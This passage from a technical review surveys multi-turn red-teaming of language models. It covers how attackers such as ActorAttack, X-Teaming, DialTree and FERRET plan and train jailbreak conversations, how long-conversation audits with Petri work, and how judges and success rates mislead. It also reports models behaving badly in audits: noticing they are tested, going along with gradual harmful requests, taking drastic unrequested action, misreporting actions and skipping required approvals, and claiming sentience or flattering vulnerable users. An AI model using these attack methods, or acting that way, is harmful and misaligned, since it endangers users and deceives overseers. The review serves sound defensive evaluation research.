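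Ren and colleagues' attacker, ActorAttack (later renamed ActorBreaker), plans around people, books, organisations and other "actors" connected with the goal. It uses a language model to list actors of six types, such as those that create, spread or regulate the harmful thing. For the railway chatbot's exercise goal, these might include a famous hillwalker or a guidebook to walks from stations. Starting from each actor, the attacker writes a chain of topics leading to the goal, and then the messages.

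While writing those messages, the attacker also simulates the target's replies, so it can prepare the whole conversation without calling the target. This assumes that models trained on similar data answer similarly. In an optional step, the attacker compares the simulated replies with the real ones. It starts again with another actor if the target lacks the information to answer, and softens the wording if the target refuses. Across five targets, the prepared conversations succeeded on 73% of requests without this step and 81% with it, so most of the successes didn't depend on adapting to the target.

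Using more types of actor also helped. Attacks using one type succeeded on 44% of requests against GPT-4o, and attacks using all six succeeded on 80%. Ren and colleagues take this as evidence that different types expose different weaknesses. But each type added three attacks per request, and the researchers didn't test 18 attacks from one type, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

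Tests by Ren and colleagues also show why relevance needs its own check. A safety classifier rated messages from Chain of Attack, another multi-turn method, as less and less toxic as the conversations went on. Ren and colleagues found that the messages were drifting from the goal. A tester who looked only at the classifier's ratings could have mistaken this drift for a subtler attack.

### A planner with feedback

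*X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among four models. A planner writes up to 50 plans for each goal in sets of ten, using earlier plans to avoid repetition. Each plan specifies a persona, a situation, an approach and the purpose of each turn. An attacker writes the messages, and a verifier scores every reply from 1 to 5 for how fully it meets the goal. If the score holds or rises, the attacker moves to the next step. If it falls, an optimiser rewrites the message up to four times. If a plan ends with turns left, the planner extends it.

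The verifier's scores give the attacker feedback at every turn, which eases the credit problem, but they also favour attacks that make visible progress. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) notes that ActorAttack holds back harmful content until late in the conversation. A verifier that scores only progress so far would give such an attack low scores until the end.

X-Teaming succeeded on 94% of requests against GPT-4o and 98% against DeepSeek V3. Its plans had an average embedding distance of 0.70, compared with 0.28 for ActorAttack's, but the distance between the messages it sent was only 0.47, compared with 0.29 for ActorAttack's. So much of the variety in the plans disappeared when the attacker carried them out. Some of that variety may have come from personas, which the planner must change from plan to plan but which can change while the strategy stays the same.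 A tester who stores plans, as EvoFlint does, should also measure how varied the conversations are.

Rahman and colleagues also varied the number of turns and plans against a Llama model trained to resist multi-turn attacks. The success rate rose from 20% with two turns to 93% with eight, then fell to 88% with ten. They suggest that it fell because long conversations dilute the context, but the percentages appear to come from a test set of 41 requests, so the fall would be a difference of two requests. Raising the number of plans from 10 to 40 increased the success rate from 71% to 98%, though each extra plan also gave the attack another attempt, as extra actors did in ActorAttack.

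Those extra attempts account for much of X-Teaming's high success rate. In tests reported with a later attacker, DialTree, X-Teaming succeeded on an average of 45% of requests across four targets when allowed one attempt per request, and 79% when allowed five.

### Learning a policy from a tree of conversations

*Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* describes DialTree, which trains the attacker instead of instructing it. The training objective is the usual expected reward minus a KL penalty, applied to whole conversations. The reward is 1 if a safety classifier scores any of the target's replies above 0.5 for harm, and 0 otherwise. Each of the attacker's actions consists of a message and some reasoning that the target doesn't see.

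For each goal, the attacker writes four candidates at the first turn and four more from every surviving branch, for up to five turns. Training removes candidates that lack the reasoning or the message, or that have gone off topic. If more than 32 branches remain, it keeps 32 at random. These are the settings in the last row of the cost table, so training makes at most 340 target calls per goal on each pass. Random selection doesn't penalize attacks that develop slowly, and keeping 32 branches means all four openings will nearly always survive unless a filter removes them.

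The tree also helps assign credit to individual turns. Suppose eight conversations branch from two openings, four from each. Three of the conversations that begin with opening A succeed, and one that begins with opening B does. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. Ignoring differences in length, the advantages for opening A add up to 3 − 1 = +2, and those for opening B add up to −2. Training therefore shifts the attacker toward opening A, even though one conversation that began with it failed. With eight unrelated conversations, each opening would get a single +1 or −1, and much of that would be luck.

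DialTree's topic filter is looser than the one in Tree of Attacks with Pruning, which checks whether a prompt requests the same information as the goal. DialTree uses a classifier to estimate the probabilities that a message follows from the goal, is neutral towards it or contradicts it, and removes the message if the first two add up to less than 0.9. A gradual attack needs harmless opening questions, which can pass as neutral, but a message on an unrelated subject may also pass.

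The format filter revealed a training problem. Each message needs markers to separate the reasoning from the text for the target. When a conversation fails, training makes everything in it less likely, including the correct markers. Within 40 steps, nearly all conversations contained a malformed turn, and the reward fell almost to zero. Leaving the markers out of the update whenever a conversation has a negative advantage kept the share of malformed conversations below 50% for most of training.

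### What DialTree's experiments show

The developers started with Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned it on 397 example conversations and trained it on 500 goals against a target model with one billion parameters. They then tested it on 200 new requests from HarmBench, with one five-turn conversation per request and no tree search. GPT-4o judged the replies, and only the highest score for harm counted as a success.

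DialTree had an average attack success rate of 81.5% across 12 targets, compared with 37% for X-Teaming, the next best attacker. It succeeded 71% of the time against Claude 4 Sonnet, while no earlier method exceeded 26%. Reinforcement learning more than doubled the fine-tuned model's success rate, from about 37%.

A smaller version, with 200 training goals and two candidates per turn, shows how much each part contributed.

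| Success rate | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree and both filters | 71.5% | 86.5% | 70.5% |
| No format filter | 62.5% | 75.5% | 58.5% |
| No topic filter | 61.5% | 83.0% | 63.5% |
| Neither filter | 47.0% | 69.5% | 37.0% |
| Both filters, no tree | 59.0% | 81.0% | 59.0% |

Removing both filters lowered the rate by 25 points on average, and removing the tree lowered it by about 10, so the filters mattered more than the branching. These rates have no error margins. Over five training runs of DialTree, the standard deviation was 6 points against GPT-4o and 11 against Grok-4, so small differences in the table may be noise.

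Success also rose as the developers lengthened the tree from one turn to five, then dipped slightly at seven. They suspect that a single reward at the end is too sparse a signal for longer conversations. They propose rewarding intermediate steps, though this could bring back the preference for visible progress.

There is less evidence on variety. The developers measured self-BLEU, or word overlap, among the conversations generated in the first 100 training steps. It fell from 0.55 with one candidate per turn to 0.16 with four, then rose to 0.27 with eight, as similar candidates began to appear. Because these scores cover only early training, they are little evidence of how varied the finished attacker's conversations are. Nothing in the objective rewards variety, and the KL weight *β* is only 0.001. In the earlier example of two strategies that succeed 62% and 52% of the time, the ideal odds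 of choosing the first over the second at that weight would be about 10⁴³ to 1.

The developers also read the finished attacker's conversations and identified ten patterns, including gradual escalation, fictional framing and switching between languages. They report that several were absent from the 397 examples, which suggests that training went beyond its starting material. But the list doesn't show how often the attacker uses each pattern, and an attacker could use all ten while still opening 95% of its conversations with the same fictional frame.

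### FERRET and the search for better openings

DialTree and the planned attackers all start from a given goal. *FERRET* (Mehrabi, Albiero and colleagues, 2026) starts from a written policy and lets the attacker come up with its own opening messages. In "horizontal expansion", the attacker writes an opening message, records whether it worked and uses samples from that record to write the next. In "vertical expansion", it continues each opening into a conversation of text and images. "Meta expansion" encourages it to invent new strategies along the way, though the experiments don't isolate its effect.

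Mehrabi and colleagues ran FERRET and GOAT for three turns per conversation and measured success and variety over 3,900 examples. Against Llama 4 Maverick, FERRET succeeded 21.7% of the time and GOAT 18.1%. FERRET's attacks were also slightly more varied by embedding distance (0.252 compared with 0.226). FLIRT, an earlier single-turn attacker, had the most varied attacks (0.266) but the lowest success rate (12.8%). The attacks cover many policies and FERRET chooses its own openings, so these distances reflect differences in topic as well as strategy.

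FERRET's success rate depended heavily on which past attempts the attacker saw. The attacker succeeded 33% of the time when it saw only past successes, 22% when it saw a random mix, and 16% when it saw only failures. Seeing only successes could easily make an attacker repeat them, but Mehrabi and colleagues report only success rates for this comparison. A tester who copies the best setting should first check whether it makes the openings more alike.

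FERRET checked relevance with Llama Guard, which judged whether a conversation broke the stated policy. Trained human labellers then rated 1,000 of the conversations and found violations in 27.4%, compared with the classifier's 21.7% for the full set. For the single-turn version, the labellers found violations in 6% and the classifier in 13.7%. Mehrabi and colleagues say the human results support the automated ones. Both methods found more violations with the multi-turn version, but the classifier seems to have understated how much the extra turns helped.

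### Testing multi-turn attackers for collapse

Song and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether multi-turn attackers collapse, using several attackers on the same 159 HarmBench requests. In the table, variety is the distance between attacks on the same goal after removing the goal from the embeddings. The last column shows the number of model calls needed to write one attack.

| Attacker | Llama 3.1 8B, 1 attempt | Llama 3.1 8B, 10 attempts | Claude Opus 4.6, 10 attempts | Variety | Calls |
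|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 34% | 74% | 41% | 0.29 | 11 |
| GOAT | 4% | 51% | 3% | 0.29 | 20 |
| ActorAttack | 10% | 21% | 11% | 0.16 | 5 |
| X-Teaming | 22% | 79% | 20% | 0.30 | 7.5 |
| SEMA | 71% | 98% | 25% | 0.17 | 1 |
| CoFiBreak | 69% | 98% | 53% | 0.36 | 1 |

SEMA and CoFiBreak, the latter built by Song and colleagues, are trained models that write all their messages before the conversation begins, so they can't adapt to the target's replies. They still did best against Llama 3.1 8B, but they were also trained against that model, so the results for Claude are a fairer comparison. Against Claude, Crescendo beat every attacker except CoFiBreak, despite being the oldest and simplest method in the table.

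Song and colleagues trained CoFiBreak with the same training target and the same split of goals as SEMA. SEMA's training rewarded only success, while CoFiBreak's also rewarded variety. The two succeeded about equally often against the training target, but SEMA's attacks were less than half as varied as CoFiBreak's. Training on success alone thus seems to narrow conversations much as it narrows single prompts, without making them more successful.

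CoFiBreak's reward has two parts, one for using strategies that are rare among the current attempts and one for differing in content once the goal is removed. In a smaller test on 30 requests, ordinary within-goal distance was 0.26 with both parts, 0.24 without the strategy reward and 0.18 without the content reward. First-attempt success also fell, from 67% with both parts to 57% without the strategy reward and 60% without the content reward. Roughly doubling the chosen weight on variety lowered success within five attempts from 93% to 73%.

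The test compares finished attackers, so it doesn't show when the narrowing began or whether it started with the opening message, as Tava found for single prompts. Also, the evidence that training narrows variety comes from two attackers, SEMA and CoFiBreak, that write the whole conversation in advance. A trained attacker such as DialTree, which reads each reply before writing the next message, might keep more variety because different replies need different follow-ups. Or it might learn one opening that makes most targets reply in the same way. To find out, its developers could save copies of the attacker during training, run each against the same targets and count the strategies used at each turn.

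## Testing long conversations

Nearly all the multi-turn attackers described so far stop within ten turns. Two open-source tools from Anthropic, Petri and Bloom, run longer tests. In Petri, the tester writes a short seed instruction that describes a situation, such as a user in a manic episode who wants encouragement. An attacker model, which Anthropic calls the auditor, invents the user, carries on the conversation and makes up the results of any tools the target calls. A judge then scores the transcript on dimensions such as sycophancy. Bloom uses the same three roles to examine one chosen behaviour in more depth. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools, so that outsiders will see Petri's results as neutral.

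### How long tests and real conversations are

| System | Most turns per conversation |
|---|---|
| FERRET | 3 |
| GOAT, DialTree | 5 |
| Crescendo, in a common implementation | 8 |
| EvoFlint, ADVERSA's main experiment | 10 |
| Bloom, by default | 15 |
| Petri, by default | 30 |

The defaults for the last two come from their documentation, Meridian Labs' *Evaluation* and *Running Audits*. Petri's limit counts every turn the attacker takes, including turns spent simulating tools, so 30 turns can include far fewer than 30 user messages. Many conversations also end early. EvoFlint stops after three refusals in a row, and the original version of Bloom, as Anthropic describes it, ends the conversation as soon as the attacker elicits the intended behaviour.

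Three sources show how long real conversations last. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) counts pairs of assistant and user messages, which are roughly turns, in two public collections, WildChat and ShareChat. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) covers customer-service agents in daily use. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studies 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The figures given here for that last study are its message counts divided by two.

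| Conversations | Median turns | Mean turns |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat, ChatGPT | 2 | 3.3 |
| ShareChat, ChatGPT | 3 | 7.5 |
| ShareChat, Gemini | 3 | 11.2 |
| ShareChat, Perplexity | 1 | 1.6 |
| Customer service | 3 | not reported |
| Users who reported harm | about 7 | about 40 |

Ordinary conversations are shorter than most automated tests. The tests leave out a small number of very long conversations, which raise the mean length for Gemini to almost four times the median. In customer service, the 95th percentile was ten turns, so a ten-turn test of the bank's assistant would be at least as long as nearly all its real conversations. A fraudster, however, can continue for as long as the bank allows. Some of the users who reported harm exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a chatbot within months.

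### What happens to the attacker

A longer conversation gives the attacker more chances to lose its plan or persona, as Owiredu-Ashley's attacker did after about 15 turns. If the chance of this is 2% at each turn and the attacker never recovers, it still has both in 82% of conversations after 10 turns, 55% after 30 and 13% after 100.

Early mistakes also stay in the history. Suppose a simulated fraudster tells the bank's assistant at turn 3 that he is a joint account holder and at turn 40 that he is the holder's son. The contradiction, which a careful human fraudster would have avoided, gives the assistant a reason to refuse.

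Petri's judge scores two such problems directly, as "auditor_failure" and "stuck_in_loops". Meridian Labs advises testers to check these scores before comparing targets, and to drop or rerun the conversations with these problems. Dropping them can bias the comparison if one target causes these problems more often than another, so a report should give the number dropped for each target.

EvoFlint's phased plans are another remedy. Qiao and colleagues argue that an attacker working from a single prompt drifts from its strategy, while a fully scripted dialogue is brittle and easy for the target to detect. When a phase ends, EvoFlint rebuilds the attacker's context around the next objective and adds a short summary of what the target has revealed so far. Without the summary, the attacker would tend to plan around only the last few turns.

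Training an attacker for long conversations is even harder because rewards become rarer. Each conversation gets one reward, so 1,000 turns yield 200 rewards if conversations last five turns, but only ten if they last 100. If all the conversations in a group fail, they get the same reward, so group relative policy optimisation gives each an advantage of zero and the attacker learns nothing from them.

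In some of its training tasks, OpenAI's GPT-Red could steer a conversation over several turns before making the harmful request. Multi-turn attacks are still a smaller part of its training, and Wallace and colleagues plan to add more. GPT-Red is the most heavily trained attacker, but it therefore provides little evidence that reinforcement learning works for conversations of tens or hundreds of turns.

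### Failures that build up gradually

In some failures, no single reply is bad. Suppose a customer spends 40 turns talking to the bank's assistant about a fund. The assistant agrees that the fund has done well, then that the customer has thought carefully, and then that waiting has a cost. None of these replies recommends buying the fund, but together they amount to investment advice, which the bank's rules forbid. A judge that scores each reply separately and keeps the highest score could easily pass the whole conversation. Petri's judge reads the full transcript, so it is more likely to notice the trend, although judges can also make more mistakes on long transcripts.

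Moore and colleagues collected chat logs that contain many conversations of this kind. They used a language model to label 391,562 messages with 28 codes and checked a sample by hand. The chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. One such message might pass for flattery or role play, but over hundreds of messages these claims formed part of what the researchers call a delusional spiral, in which the user and the chatbot reinforce each other's claims.

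When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation tended to last more than twice as long. Romantic talk may prolong conversations, or it may appear among people who were going to talk for longer anyway, and the logs can't show which. All 19 people had reported harm, so the figures don't show how common such conversations are among other users.

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) turned some of these logs into a test, *DelusionEval*. They selected 589 stretches of conversation, averaging about 19 messages, from 18 of the users. At each user message, they gave the target the recorded conversation up to that point and judged its next reply. They then repeated the test with more of the earlier conversation included. Among replies to users who expressed suicidal thoughts, the share that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 extra messages. A test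 limited to the short stretches would have understated this failure rate by about a quarter.

A longer history contains more bad replies for the target to imitate, which might explain the increase, so the researchers controlled for how often earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. Each extra 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional replies by about four percentage points and lowered the rate of replies that discouraged harm by about the same amount. Extra messages had no clear effect on sycophancy or on replies that facilitated harm.

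The choice of model mattered more than these differences in length. On the short stretches, 50.3% of GPT-4o's replies were delusional, compared with 15.6% of GPT-5.4's. A developer with little money for testing could reasonably compare models on short stretches first, then test the ones it might release on longer histories.

### The cost of rereading

A language model normally has to process the whole conversation again each time it replies. If every turn adds 500 tokens, a conversation of *n* turns requires the target to process

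500 · (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = 250 · *n*(*n* + 1)

tokens. The total is 27,500 for 10 turns, 232,500 for 30, and about 2.5 million for 100. Ten times as many turns therefore costs about 92 times as much. The assumption of 500 tokens is realistic: in *ThoughtTrace* (2026), which studied real conversations, the median user message had 13 tokens and the typical reply about 561.

That total covers only the target. The attacker also rereads the conversation, and Meridian Labs says the attacker usually uses the most tokens of the three models in Petri because it also reasons about what to do next. A judge that scores every reply has to reread the conversation as well.

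Caching reduces the bill because the provider stores its processing of the earlier conversation and charges full price only for the new tokens, which total 50,000 over 100 turns. Providers usually still charge something for the stored part. Caching works only while the beginning of the conversation stays the same, so a system that replaces old messages with a summary loses some of the saving.

Searching for attacks multiplies this computation because it takes many conversations. EvoFlint's schedule allows up to 1,350 per target. Without caching, the target would process about 37 million tokens across all 1,350 if each conversation had ten turns, and about 3.4 billion if each had 100. Qiao and colleagues say their budget already determined when their ten-turn experiments ended.

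### Shortcuts and what they distort

Starting from a recorded conversation avoids most of the computation. At 500 tokens a turn, a history of 175 turns (350 messages) contains about 87,500 tokens, which the target processes once before it replies. Running the same turns live would require it to process about 7.7 million tokens.

But in a recording, the user is answering a different model. Suppose the target corrects a user's mistaken belief at the third message. The test scores the correction and then discards it, so at the fourth message the user still responds to the original chatbot's encouragement. The test therefore measures how well the target handles a conversation that has already gone wrong, but not how likely the target was to let it go wrong. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that some targets might never reach that point in an ordinary conversation.

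Testing on recorded conversations can also make a target look better than it is. In the selected conversations, 86.2% of the original replies were delusional. GPT-4o had written most of them, but when the researchers ran it on the same histories, only 50.3% of its replies were delusional. Some of the drop was inevitable, because the researchers had picked those stretches for their harmful replies. They also point out that the original service may have added instructions or memories from other chats, which their test left out. Because such tests can overstate or understate failures, they are better for comparing models than for estimating how often users will see a failure.

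Another shortcut is for the tester to invent the conversation history, including the target's replies. This takes the target straight to the difficult moment, but it assumes that an adversary could have got there. The bank's customers can't write the assistant's earlier replies, so a failure that depends on invented ones doesn't show that customers could cause it. Such a failure is more relevant if the adversary uses a developer interface that accepts made-up replies. Petri can also let the attacker write the opening words of the target's next reply, but this option is off by default because many providers restrict or forbid it.

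Rewinding, which Petri allows by default, lets the attacker go back to an earlier turn when the target resists and try something else. After a 90-turn build-up, the attacker can try eight different endings without repeating the first 90 turns. But if each ending has an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of the eight will succeed 57% of the time. Reporting 57% as the success rate of a single conversation would greatly overstate the risk from a user who gets one try.

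Summaries keep the attacker's context short, but the attacker loses whatever they leave out. EvoFlint repairs failed plans from full transcripts because, according to Qiao and colleagues, summaries drop the textual cues that show what went wrong. Petri condenses the attacker's context by default when it grows too long, and Meridian Labs acknowledges that this loses some detail.

Shortening the target's own history is a more serious change, because it alters the system being tested. Suppose the bank's service replaces old messages with a summary after 50 turns. The summary might present a fraudster's claim to be a joint account holder as fact and omit the assistant's doubts about it. A test that always sends the full history would miss this weakness. If the real service cuts or summarises conversations, the test should do so in the same way.

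### Simulated users and targets that recognise a test

Most tests of long conversations use a language model to play the user, and it tends to write too much. In *Screen Before You Serve*, real customers wrote a median of 19 words per conversation, while simulated customers wrote 111. The simulated conversations had a median of six user turns, compared with three in real conversations. The simulation stopped at eight turns, and a quarter of the conversations reached that limit, so the difference would probably have been larger without it.

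Such differences can reveal to the target that it is being tested, and it may then behave better than it would with real users. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, measured this problem by looking for transcripts in which the target remarked that it was being tested. This gives a minimum, because a target can notice without mentioning it. They also showed the target a Petri transcript next to a real one and asked which was more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the target chose the Petri transcript, so 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart.

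The researchers developed critique refinement to raise the rate. Before each turn, the attacker drafts four messages. A copy of the target criticises each draft twice, the attacker revises it, and the copy then chooses the version that looks most like real use.

| Target | Realism win rate, standard Petri | With critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
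| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The targets could still usually pick out the test. The same model criticised the messages, chose among them and ranked the finished transcripts, so some of the gain may reflect that model's criteria for realism.

A transcript's length may reveal that it is a test. Half of the real transcripts came from WildChat, where the median conversation has two turns, so a target could often have picked out the real transcript just by choosing the shorter one. In another experiment, Ahlqvist and colleagues used the extra computing for longer audits instead, allowing 235 turns spread over several branches. The branches they selected for comparison were three to five times as long as ordinary Petri transcripts. Against Sonnet 4.6, the most realistic branches had a win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for critique refinement on the same seeds. But the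 most concerning branches elicited worse behaviour than critique refinement. The researchers say that longer audits are better for finding as much bad behaviour as possible, since current models rarely seem to adjust their behaviour for tests.

Copying the real setting also helps. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) supplied Petri's attacker with system prompts, tool definitions and code from real deployments. In audits of whether models cheat on tasks, the average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of cheating didn't change significantly. An add-on called Dish runs the target inside real agent software, such as Claude Code. In coding audits, it raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9% to 21%, but the other four targets' win rates were all 3% or lower.

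### When realism changes what a test finds

Greater realism can lead the attacker away from its goal, because the most realistic next message is often an ordinary one that may test nothing. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' experiments, audits followed their seed instructions less closely with more refinement, especially when GPT-5.5 was the critic. GPT-5.5 took the purpose of the test into account in its criticism only 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. The gains in realism persisted on the seeds where the attacker kept following its instructions.

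For *Petri 2.0* (2026), Anthropic rewrote the seed instructions and added a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the attacker to redo. Together, these changes cut signs of test recognition in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. Several targets also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and found that the opportunities to misbehave now came later, surrounded by routine material, and that some targets had missed them. A lower failure rate in a longer, more realistic test can therefore mean that the target never noticed the opportunity to misbehave. Testers should check for this before crediting the target with restraint.

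Critique refinement also made audits longer, less blunt and more gradual. Scores for concerning behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and fell for GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's bad behaviour in ordinary audits was drastic action nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator after finding evidence of wrongdoing. The refined audits no longer put it in situations that prompted such action. Sonnet 4.6 went along with harmful requests that came up gradually or as part of routine work, often after recognising in its reasoning that something was wrong. It had refused the same requests when they were made openly in ordinary audits.

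In long agent tasks, Opus 4.8 also sometimes reported actions it had not performed or skipped an approval step that its instructions required. Ahlqvist and colleagues say that the shorter audits gave it fewer chances to do either. An agent that has to complete 20 steps can misreport any of them, and one false report may affect every later step. But even the refined audits stopped at 30 turns, so they don't show whether misreporting becomes more common in tasks with hundreds of turns.

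## Judging success and comparing attack success rates

Researchers calculate attack success rates (ASRs) in several ways. Chouldechova and colleagues call the name misleading, because a published ASR is usually the share of attack goals achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. Suppose a tester tries ten goals on the bank's assistant, with five conversations per goal and five turns per conversation. The tester achieves one goal in all five conversations, two goals in one conversation each, and the other seven in none. Each successful conversation contains one bad reply.

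| What the rate counts | Calculation | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 7 of 250 | 2.8% |
| Conversations | 7 of 50 | 14% |
| Goals, with five attempts each | 3 of 10 | 30% |

All of these rates are correct. The 14% describes a fraudster who tries once, and the 30% describes one who keeps trying.

### How extra attempts raise the rate

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

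1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If every goal has a 2% chance of success per attempt, ASR@50 is 64%. If one goal in ten succeeds 20% of the time and the rest never do, the average is still 2%, but ASR@50 is only 10%. The formula for repeated attempts therefore applies to one goal at a time, not to an average over goals. To predict the effect of more attempts, a tester needs to know how success rates vary between goals. *The Great Pretender* (2026) adapts a method called SABER, which fits a beta distribution to these rates and can predict ASR@1000 from 100 samples.

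Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and GCG, the search method that produces unreadable strings, scored 31%. The first attack had 392 chances to succeed at each goal, while GCG had one. With 392 tries, a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

They also sent Llama 2 7B 160 requests from another study, 50 times each, with no attack and the model's randomness set high. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of the 17 attacks in the original study scored 88% with about as many attempts, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Some of the requests were also harmless, such as a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work, so part of the 83% comes from the model answering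 ordinary questions. Even so, an attack that gets 50 attempts at a request should have to do better than sending the plain request 50 times.

### How judge errors add up

Judge errors accumulate in the same way. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one reply in 18% of harmless ten-turn conversations.

The result depends on how the tester combines the scores. If success requires two flagged replies in the same conversation, the 18% falls to 1.6%. *ATTCK-R* (2026) makes a similar argument for its own results, in which successful attacks needed violations sustained over four or five turns on average. But a rule like that would miss an assistant that disclosed a balance only once. Real errors are also unlikely to be independent, since a judge that misreads a fictional scene at turn four will probably misread it again at turn five.

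Chouldechova and colleagues express the effect of judge errors on a single-attempt ASR as

expected ASR = *t* · *α* + *f* · (1 − *α*),

where *α* is the true success rate, *t* is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and *f* is the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags. False flags matter most when the target is well defended. With a true rate of 2%, *t* = 90% and *f* = 5%, the reported ASR is 6.7%, and nearly three-quarters of the recorded successes are false.

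A judge can also be equally accurate on two models and still rank them wrongly. In one of Chouldechova and colleagues' examples, both models fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the expected ASRs are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge catches 76% of failures and wrongly flags 16% of safe replies from the first model, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the second. A tester who has measured both error rates can solve the equation for the true rate,

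*α* = (ASR − *f*) / (*t* − *f*),

which gives 50% for both models. The tester has to measure the error rates separately for each target and each attack, because both can change them.

### How judges perform on real attacks

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested how much attacks change a judge's error rates. The researchers ran five single-turn attacks on four open models and collected 6,642 human labels for the replies. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four widely used judges did little better than chance. One of them, the HarmBench classifier, correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to plain harmful requests and 58% of Gemma-27B's.

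These cases were difficult because people labelled only the replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. That left out most of the obvious refusals, which judges usually get right, so the study doesn't show that judges are wrong about half of all replies. But an ASR counts flagged replies, so errors on them affect it directly.

The errors also changed which attack looked best. Best-of-N sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request, which gives the judge many chances to wrongly flag a reply as harmful. In one comparison it had the highest reported ASR, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the share of its flagged replies that people also considered harmful.

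Adding more judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all the judges agreed and were still wrong. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first. They did not test targets with added defences, which can change how replies look. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) includes a small check that compares four judges with human labels, both with and without defences.

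*ATTCK-R* compared three judges with human labels on 279 multi-turn attack conversations. It reports F1, which combines the share of flagged conversations that were real violations with the share of real violations that the judge flagged. GPT-OSS-20B scored 86%, GPT-4o-mini 66% and Qwen-3-8B 62%. Changing the judge could easily affect a measured success rate more than changing the attack.

### Scoring each reply or the whole conversation

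Papers also differ in which part of a conversation the judge scores. According to *SEMA-Auto* (2026), the standard ASR uses only the final reply, so each conversation counts as one attempt. *SEMA-Auto* uses a separate measure when every turn counts as an attempt. Rahman and colleagues, who built X-Teaming, the attack system with a planner and a verifier, count a success if any reply gets the top score.

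Suppose the bank's assistant reveals the father's balance at turn six and refuses to say more at turn seven. A judge that reads only the final reply will miss the disclosure, while one that scores every reply can catch it but has seven chances to raise a false alarm. Neither is likely to catch a failure that builds up over several replies.

A judge that reads the whole transcript, as Petri's does, gives only one verdict, so the chance of a false alarm doesn't grow with every turn. But it may miss a single bad reply, or the attacker's obvious intentions may influence its verdict on the target. A sensible compromise is to ask for one verdict on the whole conversation, have the judge cite the replies that justify it, and have a person check a sample.

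### Five attacks under the same rules

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, measured how much budgets and judges affect published rankings. They ran five multi-turn attacks on 159 HarmBench requests, first with each attack's original settings and up to 50 interactions with the target, then with every attack limited to ten interactions and no restarts. Separately, they counted a success only if three judges agreed. These are the results for GPT-4o.

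| Attack | Original settings and judge | Limited budget | Three judges agree | Both controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

Crescendo moved from fourth place to first. ActorBreaker depended heavily on its budget because it normally starts again with a new "actor" when one fails. Foot-in-the-Door, which builds on small acts of compliance, lost almost 70 points when the other judges had to agree.

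Requiring all three judges to agree may be too strict, since a real failure goes uncounted if even one judge misses it. It may also be unfair to attacks that use a lenient judge, because they stop as soon as that judge reports a success and may never draw a reply that the other two would count. The last column is a fairer ranking than the first, but it is not an estimate of how often GPT-4o really fails.

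### The EvoFlint results

These problems can combine in one table, as they do below. The table gives Qiao and colleagues' results on the same 159 requests for EvoFlint, the attacker that keeps an archive of conversation plans, and for three of the earlier attacks.

| Target | EvoFlint | X-Teaming | Crescendo | TAP (single prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.7% | 62.3% | 53.5% | 51.6% |
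| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 20.2% | 11.3% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.7% | 17.4% | 13.2% | 8.8% |
| Qwen | 94.3% | 76.1% | 41.5% | 19.5% |
| Mean | 72.1% | 44.0% | 29.9% | 20.8% |

Rahman and colleagues reported much higher rates for X-Teaming, including 96.2% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an enlarged budget. Qiao and colleagues attribute their lower mean to newer and more robust targets, but that can't fully explain the gap, because both groups tested GPT-4o. X-Teaming's rate against it was 94.3% in Rahman and colleagues' test and 62.3% in Qiao and colleagues', while Zhang and colleagues measured 87.9% and 71.7% with their two budgets. One difference is the attacker model. Rahman and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 32B, and Qiao and colleagues used a version of Gemma 3 27B altered so that it doesn't refuse.

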